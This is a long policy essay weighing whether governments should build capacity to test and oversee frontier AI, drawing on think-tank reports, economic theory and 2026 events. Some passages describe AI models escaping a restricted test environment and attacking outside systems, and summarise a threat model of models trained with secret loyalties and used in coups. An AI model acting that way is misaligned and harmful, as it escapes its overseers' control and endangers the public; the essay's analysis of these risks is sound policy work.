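Winter and Bullock acknowledge that governments could use their new capacity to entrench themselves or punish opponents, and that this danger should seriously limit the authorities they receive. Bullock writes that a libertarian may see the strategy as handing the government a hammer on the promise that agencies won't imagine nails, and he admits that he cannot rule out abuse.

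Their main safeguard is oversight by elected politicians, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. They propose it as protection against overzealous regulators, and it makes sense for that purpose. A president who wants AI companies to prosper can tell such regulators to stop. The White House can also step in if a company has captured an agency, or if an official is pursuing a private feud.

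If the abuser is the president, White House oversight does more harm than good. Abusive instructions reach the agency through that oversight, and anything that makes the agency more responsive to the White House makes them easier to carry out. The danger may extend to agencies Congress designed to be independent. A reader commenting on Bullock's article wrote that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* had left the president able to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If so, putting new capacity in a commission of that kind would offer less protection than it once did.

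That leaves Congress, which can cut budgets, summon officials and demand documents. The president's allies there may not want to use these powers, and taking back a power usually requires a new law, which the president can veto. Winter and Bullock oppose a broad ban on state AI laws partly because they think Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, would be unlikely to reverse it. Congress would find it just as hard to reverse a mistaken grant of authority to an agency. In the European Union, they rely on the European Parliament to oversee the AI Office, which is better in one respect because the Parliament does not run the office.

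Leaving wider emergency powers off the list is a real concession, because the catastrophes that people in the field have worried about most, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with AI, call for fast action by the executive. But the government keeps the emergency powers it already has, and better information makes them easier to target.

Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models or companies count as "frontier" and so fall under the rules. They point to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature. But this authority can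 work like a new power, because the agency could also redraw the definition to cover a company the president dislikes or exempt a supporter's company. Winter and Bullock admit that flexibility reduces democratic accountability. They would limit how much authority agencies receive and again rely on oversight by Congress and the White House. When they later list the measures that they say don't lend themselves to abuse, they leave out flexible definitions.

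Winter and Bullock's case is stronger for testing. They think it quite unlikely that skill in evaluating models would contribute to bad outcomes, though they give no cases or estimates to support this judgement. There is good reason to accept it for punishment and entrenchment, because a president who wants a pretext for blocking a company's model doesn't need good evaluators. Good ones might refuse to sign the report, or resign and talk to journalists.

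Racing remains the exception, since good findings about cyberattacks also help attackers. Testing is also one of the easiest items on the list to defend. Hiring rules loose enough to bring in experts quickly could also let in loyalists. When Winter and Bullock discuss how reporting and whistleblowing could be abused, they cover excessive burdens on companies and the theft of trade secrets, but not persecution. Their suggestion that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders comes closer to addressing persecution, but it would not stop an official from misusing a file of confidential reports by hand.

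Winter and Bullock also argue that an unprepared government is more dangerous than a prepared one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that Washington will stop private companies from working on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock consider that an extremely undemocratic outcome, and they think a well-informed government with other tools available is less likely to choose it. This may be their best answer, because it means that refusing to build capacity does not guarantee a restrained state. But they also say that if Aschenbrenner is right, the project will go better with a prepared government. Both claims can be true, because the same preparation that makes reluctant leaders less tempted by a takeover would also help willing leaders carry one out.

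### The Institute for Progress and its fifth criterion

Fist and colleagues go further than Winter and Bullock by making misuse part of the test for every measure. Their fifth criterion rules out a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

In the full report behind its list, the Institute for Progress states that all 23 measures meet the criteria, but it does not show how each one meets the fifth. Its historical cases of concentrated power are all companies, with no comparable list of governments. They range from the Dutch East India Company, which killed, enslaved or expelled most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade, to Purdue Pharma and its opioids.

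The fifth criterion is also easy to satisfy because, as worded, it applies only to a new regulatory apparatus. CAISI already exists and does not regulate anyone, and the intelligence agencies are decades old. The criterion therefore does not apply to a proposal to expand either of them, however badly a future president might use the expanded agency.

One is the larger CAISI that the institute wants, with 184 staff. Some of them would work inside the frontier developers, where they would learn about major research projects and models that the companies use internally. The benefit could be large. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. According to the institute, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Government staff inside the company would have had some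 chance of finding out anyway.

They would also let an abusive controller see unreleased products and perhaps learn which employees oppose the government's plans. CAISI could also distribute favours, because the institute wants it to sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise computing for their safety teams. The institute stresses that CAISI needs both autonomy and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. That line would stop Commerce Department officials from suppressing a warning, but it would also let the White House make requests that nobody else hears about, which is close to what two former officials described to the AP. The recommendation includes no equivalent line to Congress. The design is good if the government might otherwise ignore AI, but poor if it might interfere with its opponents' companies.

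The other recommendation is wider intelligence collection. Its foreign targets are Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, researchers and technology companies. Analysts in several agencies would receive all the raw intelligence, before anyone had removed irrelevant details about Americans, such as the researchers' colleagues and correspondents. The agencies would also look for large foreign data centres and try to learn how their owners use them. The institute wants this partly so that the United States could check whether China was keeping to an agreement on AI. The same information would be just as useful to a government planning to sabotage those data centres.

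Part of the programme would operate at home, where the FBI, the NSA and the CIA would help American AI companies catch spies through closer monitoring of software, physical surveillance and operations to mislead the thieves. The threat is serious, since the institute believes that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal model weights. But a system that detects an employee copying files for a foreign government will also detect one copying files for a journalist or a member of Congress. The institute separately asks Congress to strengthen protection for whistleblowers at these companies. Under its plan, the White House would direct the intelligence programme through a classified memorandum, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agencies were watching spies or critics.

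If the fifth criterion covered existing agencies as well as new regulators, the domestic monitoring would probably fail it without published limits on whom it could watch. A reader who worries mainly about surveillance of Americans might accept the foreign collection if the agencies first removed Americans' details, but a reader who worries mainly about an arms race would have reason to reject it.

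## The case for keeping government power over AI small

The Institute for Progress would exclude a new regulator that officials are likely to misuse. Some libertarian and free-market writers, including Adam Thierer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), think officials are likely to misuse almost any agency with power over AI. Crews (2026) goes further in *Welcome to the Machine*. He thinks Washington should neither subsidise AI nor direct how companies deploy it, and that federal agencies should cut back their own use of it. Howard (2023), a defender of open models (those whose weights anyone can download and run), made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He warned that licensing and monitoring AI development would concentrate power in a few hands.

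These writers object mostly to officials having discretion and coercive power over AI, and much less to officials understanding it. Howard wants policymaking bodies to have more capacity, because officials who don't understand AI have to defer to industry. The James Madison Institute, a free-market organisation in Florida, supports voluntary testing by CAISI but opposes creating a choke point at which an agency can stop a model.

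### Weingast's dilemma

The worry about government power over AI draws on a theory about property. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast, 1995) starts from the dilemma that a government strong enough to protect property rights is also strong enough to take property.

A ruler who wants someone to build a factory will promise not to seize it, but once the factory is standing, the ruler gains by breaking the promise. An investor who foresees this builds nothing, so the ruler has nothing to tax and both are worse off. Weingast concludes that markets need institutions that commit the state to keeping its promises, and he argues that federalism was one such institution in England and the United States during their economic rise. If local governments do most of the regulating and the central government cannot easily overrule them, a business can leave a place that treats it badly,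 and that place loses the revenue.

If AI developers expect officials at CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, to pass findings about an unreleased model to a rival or use them as a pretext for a ban, they will share less, and the testers will learn less about real dangers. Credible limits on a testing body therefore make it more useful for safety as well as harder to abuse.

But the dilemma does not show that government should be small. A government too weak to seize a company's models would also struggle to prevent their theft or protect the public from the harm they could do. Economists who study how states develop note that rich countries tend to have both high taxes and secure property, and that much of East Asia grew quickly under strong states. This is evidence against the idea that prosperity requires a small state, but weaker evidence against Weingast's argument, because a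 strong state can also keep its promises.

Crews's solution is awkward for some people who share his worry, because he wants federal law to override what he considers excessive state regulation of AI. That would spare companies from following fifty sets of rules, but it would also move power to Washington, the government that American companies can least easily leave. Weingast's model requires a common market, so it supports striking down state rules that work as trade barriers, but not state regulation in general.

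### Powers that exist get used

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* predicts immense political pressure to use whatever capacity a government acquires, because AI makes it so much cheaper to watch and classify people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of this surveillance in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Suppose an AI model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, using 1,000 tokens (the units of data that models process) per frame. At 10 cents per million tokens, watching every camera for a year would cost about $30 billion. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the cost to $300 million two years later. He also notes that American law already lets the government obtain, without a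 warrant, much of what people share with banks, phone carriers and email providers, so if he is right, some of people's privacy has depended on the government having too few officials to read it all.

This is a strong argument for limiting what governments may do with AI, but a weaker one against governance capacity, because a testing body or a list of chip owners would do little to help a government monitor camera feeds.

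Patel's second argument does apply to AI regulators. Terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that an official can apply them to almost any model. An official could call a model manipulative for telling users the president's tariffs are misguided, a security threat for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an "autonomy risk" for refusing unlawful orders. The last example is particularly troubling because Winter and Bullock want officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and a regulator with a broad enough mandate could ban those systems as unsafe.

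Legislators could write narrower definitions. Winter and Bullock prefer flexible ones because narrow ones go out of date quickly, but people who fear abuse more than delay should accept that drawback.

### States exempt their own militaries

A forum essay that calls AI regulation itself unsafe argues that leaders have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on foreigners or on people who vote after today's leaders have left office. But leaders have strong reasons to want better weapons than their rivals. The essay predicts that they will restrict civilian AI and race ahead with military AI, as they did with nuclear technology. The EU's AI Act fits the first half of this prediction, since it regulates civilian AI but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

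Regulation may leave the most dangerous users alone, which is a good reason not to expect too much from it, although a rule that covers only civilian laboratories can still prevent a civilian accident. More seriously, if regulation slows everyone except the armed forces, it shifts power towards them, and society may end up with most of the dangers of AI and fewer of its benefits.

Whether that happens depends on where the military gets its AI. If it buys models from the same companies that serve the public, a rule that slows those companies slows the military too. If it has its own laboratories and data centres, the shift in power could be large. The argument also depends on the kind of regulation, because a halt or a licensing system could slow civilian work a great deal, while testing and reporting would hardly slow it. Declining to regulate would not make a government less eager to build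 weapons, since it can leave companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI.

### Incumbents capture regulators

Thierer takes his account of regulatory capture from the economist Alfred Kahn, who explained in 1971 how it can happen without bribery. A commission responsible for an industry's performance relies on the existing companies to deliver the service, so it gradually comes to treat their interests as the public's. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that capture had gone too far for reform to work, and helped Congress dismantle the board.

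Howard thinks AI licensing would produce something worse. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore let the public use powerful models only through narrow interfaces, while people inside the approved companies keep full access. If AI becomes powerful enough, that access will make them more powerful than the public. Ambitious people will then try to steal the models, or to get jobs in the companies or on the licensing board, which could become the most powerful group in the world.

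The weak point in Howard's argument is that he compares licensing with a world in which companies share their best models. By 2026 the leading American developers were keeping theirs closed, even though no federal licensing law required it. Licensing could still make matters worse by stopping newcomers from catching up.

Kahn's mechanism also applies to some agencies more than others. The airline board could keep competitors out of the market because it decided who could fly where. A testing body with no say over releases can't do that, but it can still come to see an industry's success as its own job. CAISI both tests American models and defends American technology against foreign regulation, so it has a reason to go easy on the models it tests. This is a good argument for giving the two jobs to different people.

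Well-organised groups can also win exemptions for themselves. According to the forum essay, America's environmental review law, which activists won in the 1970s, now delays solar and wind farms while exempting some oil and gas projects. AI safety advocates may likewise win a law and then lose control of its effects.

### Crises and the ratchet

Crews doubts that emergency programmes ever end on schedule. He questions OpenAI's proposal for extra unemployment support that would grow when AI disrupts the job market and phase out as conditions stabilise. He gives no figures on how often such programmes end, but the economic historian Robert Higgs built a theory on the same suspicion.

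Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew through a series of crises. When a war or depression comes, government expands quickly and stays large while the crisis lasts. Afterwards it shrinks, but not to its earlier size, so the next crisis starts from a larger base. According to the Independent Institute's summary of the book, American government was, by conventional measures, three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Part of the explanation is ideological, because people who have lived under a new power come to see it as normal. Higgs had already taken up this theme in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985).

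The 1977 emergency powers act has a similar history. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917, during the war with Germany, and Franklin Roosevelt cited it in 1933 when he closed the banks. Congress passed the 1977 act partly to limit presidents' peacetime use of the older law. Presidents have since applied the 1977 act to cloud computing.

The best-known criticism of Higgs comes from another economist, Tyler Cowen. He points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. He adds that many Western governments were growing well before 1914. An Econlib blogger who had believed Higgs for more than a decade writes that Cowen's critique changed his mind.

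Higgs has long argued that researchers should examine the scope and power of government as well as its spending. This is a fair answer to the Swedish example, because a welfare state can be expensive without giving ministers many emergency powers, and legal powers matter most here. But there is no convenient data series for changes in legal power, so the answer also makes the theory harder to test. Congress can also take powers back, as it did when it closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, although that took more than forty years.

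Even if Higgs is right, his theory does not settle whether to build capacity early. It predicts that a frightened public will accept sweeping powers after an AI disaster, and that some of those powers will remain. A country that already has a modest, well-defined agency might avoid the worst of this, which is close to what Fist and Khan argue. Higgs's followers can reply that an existing agency makes the next expansion easier, since a legislature can enlarge it quickly. The agency's charter probably matters, because a panicked legislature has less to invent if the charter already sets out what happens in an emergency and when the extra authority ends.

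### Control over speech and commerce

Many people already get news, advice and software from AI models, so a government that controls the models can influence much more than AI. Thierer writes that AI could be a "technology of freedom" or a technology of control. He accuses Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about President Trump. He also describes how the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Crews cites a 2024 House Judiciary Committee report that accused the Biden White House and several agencies of pressing for censorship, including of speech about COVID-19 and elections.

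The broadcasting case is the closest to AI governance. According to Thierer, the commission's duty to serve "the public interest" is so vague that its chairman can present a political grievance as enforcement. An AI agency that could withdraw a licence for an equally vague reason would have the same power over models. Thierer's main target is government ownership, and the steel case shows the power it adds. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump officials had discussed taking government stakes. Most of his evidence does not apply to a testing body, which would not own or license companies. He accepts rules that apply to everyone, in AI or outside it, because officials can less easily use them against one company.

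### A weak agency does not make a weak executive

A president can coerce an AI company without an AI regulator. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut the models down. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that that month's executive order on voluntary testing worked in practice as involuntary licensing.

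This is a problem for the James Madison Institute, which recommended voluntary testing in May because it needed no new legal authority. Testing is voluntary only if a company can decline without punishment, and other laws already give the president powers he could use to punish a company that declines. Patel lists several, including permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and contracts with the larger technology companies on which AI developers depend.

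Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst who opposes an "FDA for AI", accepts much of this. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the informal system lacks protections that even a heavy-handed regulator would offer. The Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds, and a similar agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Under the informal system, Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño wants Congress to write a statute covering only significant risks. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) adds that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. After the midterm elections, Londoño saw a chance for light-touch legislation that the president might sign (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*,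 2026).

Think tanks with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps with a congressional override. The American Enterprise Institute's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* warns that, without a predictable process, each improvised intervention makes the next one more arbitrary.

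Suppose a president who wants to cripple an AI company has a 60% chance of succeeding under existing law, and a new agency would raise that to 75%. Opponents can fairly blame the agency for the added 15 percentage points of risk, but not for all 75. Now suppose the statute creating the agency also makes its procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model, and subjects its use to quick court review. The chance might fall to 40%, and someone who wants to keep government power small should vote for the bill. Whether the agency raises or lowers the risk depends on whether its powers replace the old ones or add to them. Patel replies that if officials could turn laws about military supplies against an AI company, they would do far more with a law written for AI. That is a good reason to vote against a bill that leaves the older laws untouched.

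### What the holders would rely on instead

Courts are the most obvious protection against an abusive official. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, welcomes a federal judge's August ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel measure under a different law, and that ruling still stood in November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judges also need a standard for testing a decision. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute proposes that government treat like cases alike, so an order against one company's model implies similar letters to rivals with similar models. To use that test in court, a company needs to know what rivals' models can do, and much of that information is secret.

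Liability would deal with companies that cause harm. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the law to punish fraud and negligence whether or not AI is involved, and Crews adds private insurance and contracts. Neither approach gives an official a list of companies to favour or punish. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has one chance in a thousand of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Insurers have limits too. Howard's version is even weaker, because he would mostly hold the user responsible and hold the maker of a general-purpose tool liable only if the maker was negligent.

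Government testing could also undermine liability. Londoño asked in a Cato Institute statement whether a developer would still be liable for damage if it made a false safety claim but received official approval. A legislature could address this by stating in law that passing a test is no defence.

Howard would rather give everyone access to powerful models, since most people are not criminals and many would use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. He adds that effective control of training would eventually require monitoring personal computers, because volunteers can pool their machines over the internet. This is a serious warning about where monitoring could lead, though frontier training still takes place in enormous clusters. His case for waiting is weaker now than when he made it. In 2023 he wrote "We have time" and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general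 intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, up from low single digits a year earlier. Open models also cannot be recalled, so the case for releasing them depends on defense keeping pace with attack.

Competition is meant to keep any one company from becoming too powerful. Thierer notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. Patel admits that competition does less to restrain the state. If three companies refuse to help with mass surveillance, the government can find a fourth, or wait about a year and run an open model. So he wants laws that forbid the surveillance itself, along with other destructive uses.

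All of these replies depend on no company becoming too powerful for the law to control. Howard feared that a few groups with full access to AI could become stronger than any state, though he thought regulation would cause this. Patel concedes that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. He expects many competitors instead, and says this is his main disagreement with people who want more government control. If he is wrong, the first sign might be an unreleased model far ahead of its rivals, and a government without testers or reporting rules would learn of it only if the company chose to disclose it.

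## Whether withholding public capacity leaves power with private developers

If a legislature votes against creating a testing body, the models that body would have tested still exist, and someone still decides when to release them, who may use them and how much the public learns about their dangers. Supporters of public capacity therefore argue that refusing to build it is also a choice about who holds power, and that the ways a government could abuse an agency should be weighed against the risks of leaving these decisions to whoever makes them without one.

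That is hard to dispute, but the power doesn't necessarily stay with private developers. It might go to a president who uses laws written for other purposes, or to whoever drafts a new law in the weeks after a disaster. The value of building capacity now differs in each case.

### Three baselines

Suppose developers alone decide when to release a model, and no official can see it beforehand or delay it. A testing body would then give the government information it couldn't otherwise get, and whoever controlled that body could do a lot of good if they used it with restraint. But any abuse of it would also be new, because officials had no such power before. People who trust company executives more than politicians could reasonably decide against building one.

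If public capacity is withheld, the state may still act, using blunt existing powers and with nobody who can judge a technical claim. The export-control order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 came close to this. In that case, a president who wants to hurt a company already has the means, so new capacity adds less to the danger, mostly by helping him target the company more precisely. A restrained president gains a great deal, because expert staff can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. This baseline strongly supports building expertise but gives much weaker support to adding new coercive powers.

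Finally, the state might do nothing until a shock and then build in haste. Winter and Bullock recall that some epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less common than flu, another case of experts missing exponential growth. If the government will end up with an agency either way, refusing to build one now only delays the risk of abuse by some years, and the law that eventually creates the agency may be badly drafted.

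Escapes by AI models from their developers' control have already led to proposals for new powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes it, would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model in a catastrophic emergency. Another bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. The 48-hour requirement would prevent the executive from keeping that information to itself, but legislators in a hurry could easily leave out such a detail.

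A country can pass through all three situations. In 2026 American developers mostly decided for themselves, the state intervened bluntly in June, and a shock could still come. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a paper about how a government might run a single national AI programme, gives a reason to doubt that developers will be left alone for long. It notes that governments were far more involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications than they have been in AI, and expects Washington to want more control as it becomes more aware of AI's implications for national security. If so, someone who opposes an agency to keep the state out of AI may only affect how the state gets involved.

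### What developers control today

A frontier developer holds its models' weights, so it can run a model without its safeguards or train it to behave differently. The developer also decides when to release a model. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies were using models internally for months before the public got them, and that their employees could use versions with few safety guardrails. The developer also sets the rules for what customers may do and can refuse to serve a customer.

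This control has limits. Courts can order a company to stop, and California requires incident reports. Developers may also need the state's protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing their model weights. Some developers also want public rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. OpenAI has its own reason to want a single federal framework, which would be easier to follow than a growing collection of state laws, but it probably wouldn't ask for rules if it expected to benefit from having none.

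Developers also hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

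METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

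Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good if the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, since people who fear a race should not want every laboratory to read them. But a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders would need the redacted text to tell which motive Anthropic had.

Redaction had mattered much less in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside their companies. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of them withheld anything important to its conclusions. This may be because competitors learn little about building a better agent from evidence that one misbehaves, whereas evidence about research speed may come close to showing them how to achieve it. If that is right, companies will be most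 secretive about automated research, which is also what many people worry about most.

A developer's public statements can also give a different impression from what it knows. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

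Outsiders who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models ruled out this explanation.

The public knows all this only because Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access. A developer that allows no outside access gets no press coverage of redactions, so judging companies by the secrets they are known to keep rewards the ones that hide the most.

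None of this necessarily requires a new legal power. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which it can already do. But somebody has to understand the documents a subpoena produces. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Congress would need a few people who could do that work. METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks.

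### A danger that runs through companies and governments

*AI-enabled coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for Forethought in April 2025, gives reasons to fear power over AI in the hands of elected officials as well as executives. It examines how a small group could seize a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

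The first danger is AI staff that obey one person, leaving nobody to refuse an order. The second is secret loyalty. An executive whose AI workers do the company's research could tell them to train the next models to serve him covertly, and those models would pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build. Eventually the army might buy a system that passes every security test and later takes orders from the executive. The third danger is exclusive access. If only a few people can use the best AI for hacking or strategy, nobody else can match them.

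The authors consider heads of companies and heads of government throughout, and the table sets their examples side by side.

| | Head of a company | Head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI staff | Replaces engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, however unethical | Fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first |
| Secret loyalties | Has AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into later models | Has an official or ally do so in a model the state will use |
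| Exclusive access | Demands an unmonitored model, citing productivity | Demands one, citing national security |

In one scenario, a company automates its own research, then much of industry, and builds a huge workforce of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of drones. In another scenario, a government centralises AI development for national security, and the president and a few officials keep the best hacking tools to themselves. The president then uses the tools to take over the army's robots and disband the legislature.

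Some people expect armies to automate too slowly for this. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that the real difficulty in government was getting the military to use AI at all. He thought it would take 15 to 20 years, perhaps more, to connect all the military's equipment through a common system, and noted that some nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. Slow adoption makes a sudden robot coup less likely but doesn't rule one out. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader also wouldn't need robots to use AI for propaganda or to find legal ways around a constitution.

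METR's estimate also matters because secret loyalties become easier to insert when AI does the research and fewer people look at the code. If AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, those conditions are closer than they were in 2025, although METR's finding is not evidence that anyone has inserted a secret loyalty.

So transferring power from companies to a government would not remove the danger, and could increase it if the government replaced several competing developers with a single project of its own. Forethought wants more public oversight but advises against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. These recommendations are consistent because a testing body adds people who understand frontier models without taking the models from anyone, while a national project puts both the models and the expertise under one authority. Forethought also wants governments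 to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company or official can corrupt all of it.

This kind of oversight may miss a well-hidden loyalty if the auditors have weaker AI than the developer or can't see its training data. The authors also admit that a powerful leader could dismantle many protections on the way to seizing power, but they reply that many leaders are probably opportunists who would attempt a coup only if it were easy. That is plausible, but it is less reassuring about a ruler who already plans to stay in power.

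### Rasser's argument about capture

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that capture is already happening without an AI agency. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, cites a case from June in which the government acted after a competitor privately reported a weakness in Anthropic's models to a cabinet secretary. Officials had no trusted procedure for checking the report, so in effect they took one company's word over another's. Opponents of an AI agency often say that industry would capture it or that politicians would bend it to their purposes, but Rasser argues that any risk a proper agency carries is "strictly less" than the risk of a system that depends on which chief executives have personal access to which secretaries.

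He treats evaluating a model and having legal authority to act on the result as separate problems, and he wants Congress to solve both. His proposed agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim against what it already knew about the model, and could then issue a temporary order. He would add safeguards on these powers, such as fixed terms for the agency's leaders.

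Better information would clearly help a restrained government. A competitor who exaggerates a flaw is much less likely to succeed if officials can reproduce the test and check whether other companies' models have the same flaw. But in June the United States already had CAISI and its testing agreement with Anthropic, and by Rasser's account the government still acted without independent validation. So a lack of evaluators can't be the whole explanation. Officials also had no duty to consult the evaluators they had, and a larger agency that the president could ignore would not have created that duty.

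Rasser's agency would also extend the government's reach, since every frontier developer would need to pass its review, even those that had never attracted a complaint. Its milder remedies have a similar effect. Rasser wants officials to be able to require a patch, narrower access or more detailed logging, so they don't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting a model down. These options would help a restrained official avoid an excessive response, but an abusive official who might hesitate to shut down a popular model could quietly order its developer to keep more detailed records of what users ask.

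Whether capture would become less of a problem therefore depends on how often the agency acts as well as how fairly. Suppose that without an agency the government orders a shutdown once every two years, and half the time it does so to please a rival or settle a score, which makes one bad shutdown every four years. Now suppose an agency reviews 40 models a year and gets 2% of them wrong for such reasons. That makes about three bad decisions in four years, even though the agency is far fairer. Rasser is right only if each of these does less than about a third of the damage of a bad shutdown. If each does a tenth, for example, the total damage falls by about two thirds.

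These invented figures also apply only if the agency's powers replace export controls. If the powers are added to export controls instead, the bad shutdowns continue alongside the bad reviews. "Strictly less" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it may be true of a particular statute.

### Private regulators and their public supervisor

Rasser's agency would rely partly on private evaluators that it accredits. Some writers would go further and leave most regulation to private bodies, hoping to oversee developers without giving officials direct control of them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed such a system in a 2023 paper on regulatory markets. The government would license several private regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. Each company would have to choose one but could switch later. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company that the system would cover.

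Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adapts the idea. A public commission would license technically skilled private bodies that are independent of industry. These bodies would write safety and security standards and audit developers about once a year. In his version, participation is voluntary. A developer that joins and passes is protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

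Ball prefers regulatory markets to a single government regulator mainly because he expects interest groups to take over the regulator. Teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies may want to slow down a technology that threatens their jobs or profits, and they could pressure an agency created to prevent catastrophes into doing so. He also doubts that Congress would fund such an agency properly, since the bureau that enforces chip export controls has long been underfunded despite support from both parties. Even so, he told 80,000 Hours that he was only about 65% to 70% happy with regulatory markets.

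The design gives officials less power than a licensing agency would. A developer that loses its certificate can still release its models, and has to defend itself in court like any other company. Private auditors can be tough on the companies they examine. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. But METR took no money from Anthropic. A certifier that competes for developers' business has a reason to be gentler, because developers can leave a certifier they find too strict.

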